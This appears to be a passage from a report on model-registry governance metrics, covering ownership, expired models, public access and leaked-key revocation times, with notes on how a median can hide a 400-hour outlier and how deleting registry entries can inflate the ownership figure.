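|---|---|---|
| Models whose owner and deputy both answered a message | 164 ÷ 200 | 82% |
| Models past their expiry date without a decision | 18 ÷ 200 | 9% |
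| Models that outsiders can open without approval | 3 ÷ 200 | 1.5% |
| Working keys that no current job needs | 15 ÷ 120 | 12.5% |
| Time from finding a leaked key to confirming that it no longer works | Median of nine cases | 5 hours |

The three models that make up the smallest percentage are the most urgent, because strangers may be copying them now. The 18 overdue decisions can wait for the weekly review.

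The median in the last row doesn't reflect a serious failure, in which one key kept working for almost 17 days after somebody found it. The nine cases took 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8, 20, 70 and 400 hours, so the company should report the longest time next to the median.

The ownership figure can rise without any model gaining an owner. If an administrator removes 20 models without owners from the registry but leaves their files in storage, the figure rises from 82% to 91% (164 ÷ 180). The company can prevent this by counting models in storage instead of entries in the registry. If the storage buckets on its bill contain another 30 models that the registry doesn't list, the true figure is 71% (164 ÷ 230).
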